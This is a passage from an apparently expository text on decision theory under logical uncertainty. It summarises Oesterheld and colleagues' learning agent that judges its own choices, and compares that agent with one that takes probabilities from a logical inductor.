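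Judging choices makes it possible to handle questions that depend on the agent's own answer. In one example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the first option pays 1/2, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent that always takes the best option can't exist here. If it knew that it would choose the first option, the second would be worth 1, so it would switch, but then the second would be worth 0. Their agent learns to take the 1/2, and it never has to say what the option it turned down would have paid. It learns this because a hypothesis that recommends the first option and promises 1/2 is always correct, while the second option pays nothing whenever the agent tries it.

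A more direct approach would be to take probabilities from a logical inductor and choose the option with the highest expected reward. Oesterheld and colleagues report that this fails because it is hard to say what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. Choosing at random now and then would solve the problem, but they don't think rationality should require it. They conjecture that one could build an agent of their kind from a logical inductor with random or random-looking choices.

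Their standard guarantees nothing about any particular round, so the agent may start by paying 90 cents for the ticket. They think a theory that people could use in practice to decide what odds to offer on Goldbach's conjecture "cannot exist", and that the most anyone can ask for is learning in the long run.

A more specific objection is that the agent's estimates need not be coherent with one another. Since the agent estimates only the option it takes, it may never compare its opinions about the ten possible digits. This does it no harm as long as it faces one choice at a time, but it leaves the agent with no general view of the digit to use for a new kind of question. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their standard would make the agent's estimates coherent in the way a logical inductor's prices are.
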